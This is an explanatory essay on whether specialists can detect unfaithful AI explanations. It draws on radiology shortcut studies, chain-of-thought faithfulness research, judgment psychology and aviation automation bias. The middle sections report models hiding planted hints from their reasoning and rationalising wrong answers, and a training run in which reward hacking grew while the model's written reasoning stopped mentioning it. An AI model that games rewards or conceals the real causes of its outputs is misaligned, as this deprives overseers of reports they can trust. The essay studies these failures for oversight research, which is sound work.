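# Domain Expertise and the Detection of Unfaithful AI Explanations

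## What it means to be misled by an AI explanation

Many AI systems now give reasons along with their answers. A radiology assistant cites a feature of the film as the basis for its diagnosis, and a coding agent describes why it changed a file. The person responsible for accepting, correcting or stopping the system's outputs often relies on those reasons, because reading a paragraph is quicker than redoing the work. But a *rationale*, a verbal explanation that an AI system gives for its answer, can be sensible and still have little to do with how the system arrived at the answer. Researchers in medicine, aviation and machine learning have studied who handles this problem best, and in particular whether specialists in the task are less likely than other people to be misled, or more likely.

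Chest X-rays are the standard example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on films from large American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the films were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH Clinical Center, so a network could predict much of the answer by recognizing the hospital. A network trained to recognize the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the films, partly because of a small metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the picture. Ranking films for pneumonia by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network trained to detect pneumonia at both hospitals scored 0.931 on their films but 0.815 on films from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

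Those networks gave no verbal reasons. If one had also produced a written explanation, it could have said that pneumonia was likely because of a shadow in the lower right lung, when the network had actually responded to the hospital's marker. A radiologist who looked at the film and found a shadow roughly where the explanation placed it might then agree.

The sentence is invented, but something similar has happened with image explanations. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) swapped the left/right markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative films. This changed the predicted odds of disease more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Heat maps, which colour a film by how much each region contributed to the output, frequently highlighted the markers. Sometimes they also highlighted the lungs, as a doctor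 would hope. A doctor who saw one of those maps would have been reassured about a system that owed most of its performance to shortcuts.

Newer systems still have this problem. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) painted known lesions out of images and asked nine commercial models whether the lesions were there. The models were right 82.9% to 88.8% of the time on the original images, but they still reported the lesion in 41.1% to 61.6% of cases on the 219 erased ones. Some erasures were imperfect. Specialist readers accepted 20 of the 36 they reviewed, and on those 20 the models still reported the lesion 43.3% of the time on average. Gurram and colleagues tested only answers, not rationales, but any rationale that described the lesion in one of those 20 images would have described something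 a specialist could not find.

### Faithful, plausible and right

A *faithful* explanation correctly reports what made the system produce its output. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define this more precisely for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering. They say a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they worked together, though it can simplify the causal story instead of transcribing every internal computation. One of their conditions suggests a simple test, which is to replace a step of the written reasoning with its negation. If the answer doesn't change, the step played no part in producing it. They also require soundness, meaning reasoning that is correct by the standards of the field, although they acknowledge that a model can itself reason badly. For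 oversight, it seems better to leave soundness out of the definition, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is about the most useful thing an overseer could get.

A *plausible* explanation is one that a given reader finds convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text, so the same sentence can persuade a medical student but not a radiologist. For specialists, much of it probably comes from *agreement with domain knowledge*, which is how far the explanation cites the reasons a specialist would cite. Some papers call this "alignment", which is confusing because the word has another meaning in AI safety. The shadow in the lung convinces a radiologist because it is what a radiologist would have pointed to, but an explanation can agree completely with domain knowledge and still be false about the system.

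Whether the answer is right is a separate matter again, so there are four combinations. In the pneumonia case they look like this:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The patient has pneumonia. The system responded to the shadow and cites it. | The patient has pneumonia. The system responded to the marker and cites the shadow. |
| **Wrong answer** | The patient is healthy. The system responded to a skin fold that resembles a shadow, and cites a shadow at that spot. | The patient is healthy. The system responded to the marker and cites a shadow. |

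The top right cell is the easiest to overlook, because nothing goes wrong at the time. Barez and colleagues recount an arithmetic example. When asked for 36 + 59, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The sum was right and the method it described was valid, but the description left out part of what had produced the answer. This hardly matters for sums, but with X-rays it means that a radiologist builds up trust on films from one hospital that is much less justified when the system moves to the next.

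In the bottom right cell, the harm is immediate. In an early experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's example questions. Models then tended to choose that position on new questions. Their accuracy fell by up to 36%, and they wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the ordering. In the bottom left cell, the answer is also wrong, but a good reader has a fair chance of catching the error because the rationale points to the skin fold, which a radiologist would recognize. In real cases, unfaithful explanations are concentrated among wrong answers. Han and colleagues have varied faithfulness experimentally to test how it affects readers.

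A rationale can be false about the patient and still be faithful to how the system reached its answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, cite earlier work in which over a third of GPT-4V's correct answers to clinical image puzzles had a faulty rationale, usually because the model misread the image. Some of those rationales may have been faithful reports of a misreading, but the count covers only errors about the image and doesn't distinguish them from rationales produced after the model had reached its answer.

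### What domain knowledge can check

A radiologist who doubts an AI's explanation that a shadow on the film means pneumonia can check the film, the patient's history, an older film, or a blood test. This evidence bears on whether there is a shadow and whether it means pneumonia, but not on which part of the film influenced the AI's output. Domain knowledge lets a reader check an explanation against the world, but faithfulness depends on what happened inside the system.

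*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) argues that because nobody usually knows the true causes of a model's behaviour, nobody can check an explanation of it directly, and the practical substitute is to change the input and see what happens. In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function that draws a random whole number. Its explanation gave the function's range for the inputs 10 and 2 as 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. A competent programmer can spot this error in a few seconds by following the arithmetic, but programming skill supplies at best a guess about why the model made it. Finding the cause took an experiment on the model. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, which showed that the misleading names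 had caused it.

Inspecting a model's internals is not yet a reliable alternative. The same group gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone.

Domain knowledge is still of some use here, because a specialist who knows how films are made can suspect a shortcut that an outsider would never think of. Zech and colleagues found that their networks could perfectly separate inpatient films from emergency-department films, and only afterwards worked out that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. A radiographer at that site might have guessed this in advance. DeGrave and colleagues recommend publishing more detail on how datasets were assembled, so that domain experts can predict where confounding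 will arise. But such a suspicion still needs a test, such as swapping the marker, and the reader cannot get the result from the film alone.

Finding a false statement in an explanation doesn't show whether the explanation is unfaithful. If it cites a shadow and the lung is clear, the system may have mistaken a rib for a shadow and faithfully reported what it detected, or it may have responded to the marker and produced the usual wording for pneumonia. The radiologist should reject the output in either case. She has learned that the answer lacks support, but very little about how the system reached it.

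### How often rationales are unfaithful

Relying on AI rationales would be a reasonable risk if unfaithful ones were rare, and many researchers seem to take it. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning, and estimate that 217 of them relied on the written reasoning being faithful for part of their method or safety case. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

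Researchers usually measure unfaithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question to influence the model's answer, then checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The hint might be a note that a usually reliable user believes the answer is B. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models this way in December 2025. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials.

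Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the 20.7% figure includes the many trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. An explanation isn't unfaithful for omitting a hint the model did not use. Mehta also detected mentions by matching words and phrases, without checking the matches against human readers' judgments. The breakdown of outcomes is more informative. Excluding the condition in which the prompt told models to report hints, 382 of 3,819 responses (10%) gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and some of those answers would have been the same without it, through ordinary error. When told to report hints, models mentioned them in every trial of the main experiment, but they also reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none.

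Hints about what the user believes deserve a specialist's attention. In one of Mehta's follow-up experiments, models followed such hints 45.5% of the time, more often than any other kind, and their reasoning mentioned the hint in 43.6% of trials. A radiologist who types in her own suspicion before asking the question gives the model this kind of hint, and may get her own opinion back with new reasons for it.

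*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the better denominator, counting only runs in which the hint changed the answer. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, the share of these runs that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so even the best model left out the decisive cause about one time in ten. These models write out long reasoning before they answer. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so an overseer who sees only the final answer is less likely to learn of the hint. The exact rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Barez and colleagues also note a warning from other researchers that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

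Training can increase the share of a model's misbehaviour that its written reasoning leaves out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training pressure also fell on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended) that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage, including two details that support this finding. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the run, while the vocabulary of hacking became 61% rarer. In a comparable run without visible reasoning to put pressure on, talk of hacking stayed about level. The reasoning therefore looked better by the end of the run even though the model's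 behaviour had become worse.

There is also good evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests only look for failures, and they propose to measure what a reader can learn. A model decides, for example, whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model then has to predict what the first will answer for a patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

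gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% and was positive for every model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations of its own answers contain some information that other models lack.

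In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model being explained, the explanation was so misleading that all five predicting models made the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of taking no active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve into the men.

The two bodies of evidence are more compatible than they may seem. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the relevant causes are ordinary features listed in the question, such as age or cholesterol, and a model's training data contains many examples of explanations that cite such features. Nobody would offer a planted hint or a token in the corner of a film as a reason, even if it caused the answer. Rationales are therefore probably least informative about embarrassing causes, which an overseer most needs to know about, and most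 informative about respectable ones. The good news is also limited because the predicting readers were AI models, and it is unknown whether a radiologist would gain as much from the same explanations. All three studies used models from before the flagships of late 2026, so the percentages may have shifted in either direction.

### What studies call expertise

Whether specialists handle this better than others depends on who counts as a specialist, and studies use the word in at least four senses.

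*Domain expertise* properly means tested skill, which is a person's performance on the same task as the AI system, preferably on the same cases and without help. Lotfinia and colleagues measured this incidentally. Two board-certified radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a balanced set of 200 chest X-ray questions, while the AI systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Only this kind of measurement shows that a reader could have caught the system's errors alone.

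Years of experience are much easier to record than skill, so many studies use them, or a job title that implies them, as a proxy. But a resident in the middle of a chest rotation may read chest films better than a consultant of twenty years who last read one a decade ago.

Knowledge of AI is separate from domain expertise. Someone who has it may know that rationales can be produced after the fact and that networks pick up on scanner marks, and so have good reason to doubt the sentence about the shadow. That knowledge does not help them tell a skin fold from pneumonia. A machine-learning engineer and a radiologist reading the same output have nearly opposite blind spots, and a study that averages their results together as "experts" will hide this difference.

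Another measure of expertise is self-rated familiarity, on a scale from "not at all" to "very familiar". It is easy to collect, but it may mostly measure confidence. If confident people are more or less likely to accept explanations, a study that relies on this scale will report an effect of expertise that is unrelated to skill.

### Three ways to measure being misled

Human-factors researchers called over-reliance on machines *automation bias* long before machines explained their outputs. The term means using an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. This leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as when a radiologist confirms a pneumonia that is not there because the system reported it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks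 a small, unmarked nodule behind the heart.

Being misled by an AI explanation overlaps with automation bias, in which a reader accepts an output without searching for evidence herself, but either can happen without the other. A reader can wrongly accept an output that comes with no explanation. An explanation can also mislead a reader who does search. She may check the film, find a faint shadow at the place named in the explanation, and give it more weight than she would have unprompted. Advice to try harder would help with automation bias but might not help her.

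"More easily misled" can then mean three things, and they can point in different directions. The simplest measure is how often a person accepts wrong outputs. Another is how far the person's accuracy falls below what he or she achieves alone on the same cases. The last is the *explanation effect*, the change in how often people accept wrong outputs when an explanation comes with the bare output:

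explanation effect = acceptance of wrong outputs with explanation − acceptance of wrong outputs without

An invented example shows how they can differ. An expert and a novice answer yes-or-no questions about X-rays, and we count only the cases where the system is wrong. The expert accepts 10% of the wrong answers when seeing only the system's answer and 20% when also seeing an explanation. For the novice, the rates are 40% and 45%. Working alone on the same cases, the expert errs on 5% and the novice on 38%.

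| Per 100 cases in which the system is wrong | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when working alone | 5 | 38 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, bare output | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, output with explanation | 20 | 45 |
| Fall from unaided accuracy, with explanation | 15 points | 7 points |
| Explanation effect | 10 points | 5 points |

The expert is misled less often than the novice, 20 times against 45, but the explanation has twice as large an effect on the expert. In a yes-or-no task, accepting a wrong output is the same as making an error, so the columns can also be broken down by cause. Of the expert's 20 errors, 5 would have happened without the system, the bare output added 5, and the explanation added 10, half the total. Of the novice's 45, 38 would have happened without the system, which added 7, so most of the novice's errors come from a lack of knowledge.

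Here, the explanation affects the expert more than the novice on either scale. The expert's acceptance of wrong outputs doubles, while the novice's grows by an eighth. Among the wrong outputs each rejected without an explanation, adding one leads the expert to accept 10 of 90 (11%) and the novice 5 of 60 (8%). The gap is narrower on this second scale, and slightly different starting numbers could reverse the order, so a claim that explanations move experts "more" should specify the scale.

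Each measure is useful for a different practical decision. The acceptance rate matters when choosing which of the two should be the overseer, and it clearly favors the expert. The explanation effect matters to someone who already employs the expert and is deciding whether to display the rationale. The fall from unaided accuracy is relevant to whether a skilled reader should see the system's output before forming her own view.

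None of the three covers cases in which the system is right, but anyone deciding whether to hide rationales has to consider those cases too. Suppose the system is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. The explanation then leads the expert to accept 10 more wrong outputs. If it also raises her acceptance of right outputs from 90% to 93%, she accepts 27 more of those. Whether the explanation is worth showing then depends on how harmful a false pneumonia diagnosis is compared with a missed one.

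The measures also need different experiments. To measure the acceptance rate, a study only has to show people some wrong outputs. To measure the fall from unaided accuracy, it must have the same people, or comparable ones, do the same cases alone. To measure the explanation effect, it needs a group that sees the output without the rationale. A study that only compares explained advice with no advice cannot measure this effect, however many experts take part.

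## What judgment research says about experts and explanations

Psychologists were studying how experts judge explanations, advice and their own knowledge well before AI systems wrote rationales. The classic experiments show which abilities might protect a specialist from an unfaithful AI explanation, and which habits might lead her to accept it. They don't measure how often such an explanation would mislead her, because they didn't test specialists on any.

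### Having an answer of one's own

A specialist can work out her own answer and compare it with the system's. The better of the two radiologists whom Lotfinia and colleagues tested answered 86% of the questions correctly without help. If that radiologist's mistakes were unrelated to the system's, the radiologist would disagree with the system in 86 of every 100 cases where it was wrong. Someone guessing between yes and no would disagree in 50. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a faint or ambiguous film is hard for both the radiologist and the system. It also depends on the radiologist forming an opinion before the system's answer influences it.

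Specialists may also be better judges of the explanation itself. The best-known evidence comes from *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008), which asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 to +3. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation gave a mechanism, which was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one only restated the result, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Half the explanations also mentioned brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which added nothing to the argument.

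The raters were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. It also lowered the experts' ratings of good explanations.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people at six levels of education, from no high school diploma to postdoctoral researchers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. The added neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Based on their fitted coefficients, it stopped raising ratings somewhere between a degree in natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience, and lowered them above that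 point.

The same replication also weakens the case for protection because experts were no better than other people at telling good explanations from bad. Across all participants, the average rating was 0.89 for good explanations and 0.20 for bad ones, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Even some experts with years in academia gave bad explanations a 2 or a 3. Väth and colleagues had predicted that the gap would widen with expertise, but it did not do so reliably. However, only 84 of their participants were in the top two levels of expertise, and they recorded qualifications instead of testing skill. They also cite Hopkins and colleagues' *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), whose results suggest the opposite. That study recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy, and experts gave good explanations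 an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

So specialists seem fairly good at discounting irrelevant technical detail, but the evidence is mixed on whether they notice that an explanation is empty. Someone who knows the subject can find both faults by reading the explanation. An unfaithful rationale may have neither. If a system responds to the hospital's marker but cites a shadow in the lung, the shadow is a relevant reason and a real mechanism links it to pneumonia. A neuroscientist's ability to dismiss an irrelevant remark about the frontal lobe would not help detect that the system relied on the marker.

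For readers without such training, much of what makes an explanation satisfying has little to do with its accuracy. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) lists several features that people like whether or not the explanation is accurate, including greater length, more causal factors, and an empty label for the phenomenon. Text can be persuasive without pictures. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) cites an experiment in which brain images added nothing to the effect of the text. A language model can easily write explanations with any of the features listed above.

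### When a familiar answer comes first

A specialist benefits from her own answer only if she produces one, and research on chess suggests that seeing a good enough answer first can stop her from doing so. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution blocks a better one.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, asked strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position that had two. The "smothered mate", a trick that all young players learn, took five moves. The other win was less familiar and took three. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and all of them found the three-move win. Weaker players saw only this altered version.

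| Players | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 100% | no need to test |
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (2 standard deviations above average) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (1 above average) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

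The right-hand figures for the strong players are somewhat inflated, because those who had missed the short win were looking at nearly the same position for a second time. Even so, the familiar win cut the Masters' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, so they had not simply stopped at the first idea. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically seven to ten seconds. Twelve other experts, shown both solutions, badly underestimated the problem, guessing that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the short one.

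Among the strong players, more skill meant less fixation, and the Grand Masters escaped it entirely, so this result does not show that experts are more easily trapped than novices. But compared with their unaided ability, the Grand Masters lost nothing and the Candidate Masters lost a very large amount, while an average player who could not find the short win unaided had no such ability to lose. If oversight works similarly, the people whose performance drops most when they see the system's answer first may be competent, ordinary specialists, who are also the people most organizations can hire.

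Bilalić and colleagues then recorded where players looked, and reported in *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) that expert players who said they were searching for a better solution kept looking at the squares that belonged to the one they already had. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to tell overseers to double-check, because these players believed they were already double-checking.

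The effect depends on how good the familiar move is. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. When the familiar move was good but inferior, 8 of the 17 in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, none of the experts and fewer than half of the novices chose it, and it did not hold the experts' attention for long.

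Many wrong AI outputs are more like the blunder. If a system reports pneumonia and the lung is clear, a radiologist should notice. Fixation should matter more when the output looks plausible at first, for example when the film shows a faint shadow that could be pneumonia or a skin fold. It should matter most when the radiologist judges the system's stated reason for a correct diagnosis. If the shadow it cites is there, the reason is good enough, and nothing prompts the radiologist to ask whether the system used it. However, the chess players' familiar solution came from their own memory, and an answer from someone else might block other ideas more weakly or more strongly.

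### Overrating one's own knowledge

Experts might also be vulnerable because they think they know more than they do. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) studied "overclaiming", or claiming to know things that do not exist. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented, such as "annualized credit". People who rated their general knowledge higher claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, and their actual knowledge did not account for this. In another experiment, warning people that some terms would be fake did not remove the pattern.

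A language model can easily write a rationale that cites a nonexistent scoring rule or clinical sign, and a doctor who feels confident in chest medicine may find it vaguely familiar. In later work, summarized in the journal OBHDP (2025), the same three psychologists argue that overclaiming depends on the information around the unknown item. This matters here because a fluent rationale usually places any invented item among many true ones.

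But these experiments are about feeling expert, which is different from being expert. In one of them, researchers randomly assigned people to take an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. The easy quiz, on iconic American cities, made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed more knowledge of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon, though the quiz had presumably taught them almost no geography. Tested skill might well reduce overclaiming, since someone who knows the field's vocabulary is more likely to notice an invented term.

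Fisher and Keil studied something closer to real expertise in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016). They asked people how well they could explain various topics, then had them write full explanations, which exposed gaps they hadn't expected. People with more education accurately judged how well they could explain topics that were merely familiar, but they too overestimated how well they could explain topics related to their own college major.

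A college major is a modest kind of expertise, and rating one's own ability to explain something differs from judging another party's explanation. Still, the result suggests how a specialist could miss a gap in a rationale. She reads one that mentions the shadow and the diagnosis, fills in the steps between them in her head, and credits the rationale with an argument that she supplied herself and perhaps could not have written out in full. Having her write down the steps before accepting the output might expose the gap, although even complete reasoning about the patient would not show what led the system to its output.

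People often cite the "Dr Fox" lecture as proof that fluent nonsense fools experts. In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, 1973), an actor who knew nothing about mathematical game theory gave a talk on its application to physician education. He filled the talk with contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes. The 55 professionals and graduate students in the audiences, mostly from mental health and education, rated it largely favorably.

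This is very weak evidence about domain expertise. The study had no sensible lecture for comparison, and its questionnaire measured whether people liked the talk, which a good actor can ensure without persuading anyone. Most importantly, the listeners were not experts in game theory. The lecture is a better model of a radiologist reading an explanation full of machine learning terms, because she too is a specialist in a different subject.

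### Rejecting good advice

A specialist who trusts her own judgment may also reject outputs that are right. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave the same questions to 301 lay people and 70 professionals in American national security. Each person made an estimate, saw advice labeled as coming either from an algorithm or from other people, and then made a final estimate. The numbers were the same under both labels. Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved:

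weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

One question asked for the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. The advice was 20%, and Tesla fell short by 3,770 cars. Suppose someone began at 60% and moved to 50% after seeing the advice. They moved 10 of the 40 points toward it, which means they gave it a weight of 25%. The study scored forecasts by adding the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so 0 is the best score and 2 is the worst. Staying at 60% would score 0.72, moving to 50% would score 0.50, and moving halfway to the advice, to 40%, would score 0.32.

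Lay people gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from other people. The professionals heavily discounted both, giving advice less than the roughly 30% weight that is typical in such research. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people. When it came from an algorithm, the lay people were more accurate because the professionals had ignored most of it. The lay people did better even though the algorithm's advice was not always good. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyberattack at only 12%, but the sanctions came before the end of the year, so a person who ignored the advice may have done better on that question.

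The researchers classed the professionals as experts based on their jobs and how often they said they made forecasts, not on tested forecasting skill. The professionals were also older than the lay group, and 67 of the 70 were men. Two of the four tasks, the Tesla forecast and guessing a man's weight from a photograph, were outside their field, so the pooled result does not show that they resisted advice more where they knew more. Logg and colleagues suggest that the same habit of discounting advice might explain why doctors and pilots resist algorithms, although pilots have also made the opposite error of trusting faulty automation.

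Even highly skilled chess players can wrongly reject a good plan. In another of Bilalić and colleagues' experiments, twelve specialists in one line of play saw a position where the standard plan worked, and then one where a single changed piece ruled it out. In a third position, that piece was still on the square where it had ruled out the plan, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most players had thought of the plan and dismissed it. A radiologist who has learned that her system often errs on films from portable machines could similarly reject a correct finding because the film came from one.

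People who discount advice accept fewer wrong outputs, which can look like skill at detecting them. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 cases. A sceptical overseer accepts 60% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, while a trusting overseer accepts 90% and 60%. The sceptical overseer accepts 3 wrong outputs and the trusting one accepts 6. But both are 30 percentage points more likely to accept a right output than a wrong one, and the sceptical overseer also rejects 27 more right outputs. A study that reports only the acceptance of wrong outputs therefore cannot distinguish scepticism from skill at detecting errors.

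Logg and colleagues gave their participants advice without reasons. A rationale might overcome a professional's resistance, which would help when the advice is good. But if it persuades her by citing what she already believes, it will probably work nearly as well when the advice is bad.

### What specialists get feedback on

Kahneman and Klein's (2009) *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for documenting errors in judgment, and Klein for studying people, such as fire commanders, who made good decisions very quickly. They agreed that the work must have stable links between what a person can observe and what later happens, and that the person must have learned those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that confidence is a poor sign that either condition is met. They also noted that expertise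 is often "fractionated", meaning that the same professional has skilled intuitions about some parts of the job and unskilled ones about others.

Reading a chest film meets these conditions reasonably well. Certain shadows are regularly linked to pneumonia, and a blood test, a later film or the patient's recovery often shows whether the diagnosis was right, though the answer sometimes comes late or never. Radiologists get no such feedback on whether a system's rationale is faithful. Finding out that the system responded to the metal token in the corner, for example, takes an experiment on the system.

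The feedback she does get can mislead her. Suppose the system gives 200 unfaithful rationales, 150 of them with a correct diagnosis. In those 150 cases the patient turns out to have what the system said, so its stated reason seems confirmed. In the other 50 she learns that the diagnosis was wrong, but not why. After years of this she may be very good at predicting when the system is right but have learned nothing about when the reasons it gives are its real ones.

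The chess results fit this account. Chess has regular cues and clear feedback, and it produces some of the best-documented expertise. Bilalić and colleagues point out that the smothered mate is dangerous because it wins the game, so the player gets no sign that it is inferior. Similarly, when a false reason accompanies a right answer, the outcome gives no sign that the reason is false.

There are also probably no stable cues to learn. During the small training run that Google described, an overseer who had learned to watch for talk of reward hacking would have grown more confident in the model as the hacking got worse. Companies also replace their models often, and a cue learned on one may not carry over to the next. Training people on cases where the true cause is known, and revealing it after each one, would at least supply the missing feedback. But they would improve only if the text of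 a rationale contains some reliable sign of its faithfulness.

### Predictions

This research supports several predictions about people who work with AI outputs, and some of them could easily turn out to be false:

- People with more tested skill should accept fewer wrong outputs. Years of experience and job titles should predict this less well, and self-rated familiarity, which researchers used in a study of a restaurant game called the Diner's Dilemma, may predict it badly or in the wrong direction.
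- The explanation effect among specialists should depend on what the explanation says. Irrelevant or mistaken content should make them reject more wrong outputs. Content that agrees with domain knowledge should make them accept more, and it could move them further than it moves novices, who cannot recognize the agreement.
- Specialists should do no better than other people at telling faithful rationales from unfaithful ones when both cite sound reasons, and ordinary practice should not improve them. If they do turn out to be better, the argument from feedback is wrong or incomplete.
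- Seeing the system's answer first should cost competent specialists more of their unaided accuracy than it costs novices or the very best. Committing to an answer beforehand should reduce the loss, though it may also make them reject more good advice.
- Experienced professionals should accept fewer right outputs as well as fewer wrong ones. If only the wrong ones fall, they are detecting errors, and if both fall together, they may simply be discounting advice.

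## Pilots and controllers with faulty automation

Airline pilots and air traffic controllers must pass examinations to qualify, and airline pilots return to the simulator for regular checks. Both have worked with automated aids for decades. In simulator experiments, researchers have made the automation fail without warning and measured how often these experts accept a wrong output or miss a problem that the system didn't flag. These experiments can't measure the explanation effect, because nearly all the aids gave an alert or a command without a reason. Few of the experiments included non-experts.

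### The wrong engine

A cockpit checklist sets out the steps of a procedure, such as dealing with an engine fire. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones in a NASA simulator. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge each item they completed, while the other sensed which items were complete and marked them automatically. Twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine trip of four short legs.

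Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, reported how crews in a simulator responded to engine trouble. The checklist led them toward shutting down the first engine, which had a fire warning, but the engine instruments showed that it was recovering and that the second engine was more badly damaged. Of the crews with a self-sensing electronic checklist, 75% shut down the first engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. The crews with the self-sensing checklist also discussed less of the available information before deciding.

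These often-cited percentages probably rest on very few crews. If both papers describe the same simulation, as seems likely, each checklist had about four crews, and three shut down the first engine with the self-sensing checklist compared with one using the other. If four of the eight crews would have shut it down with either checklist, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the self-sensing group 24% of the time. The result is suggestive, and the crews' shorter discussions support it, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

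The self-sensing checklist could detect whether a crew had completed an item, so the crew might easily have assumed, wrongly, that it had also assessed the engines. Similarly, if an AI rationale correctly mentions the patient's age and an earlier film, a radiologist may assume that the system weighed the rest of the evidence equally well.

### A fire with only one sign

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a larger set of tests, in which airline pilots flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Some failures triggered no alert. For example, a new instruction from air traffic control might load incorrectly into the flight system, although the displays showed the wrong value. The pilots missed 55% of these failures.

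The researchers also staged a false engine fire. During preparation, they reminded the pilots that five indicators besides the message on the alerting display could confirm a fire. During the flight, the message appeared without any of the five, and every pilot shut down the engine. According to Aviation Today, the pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

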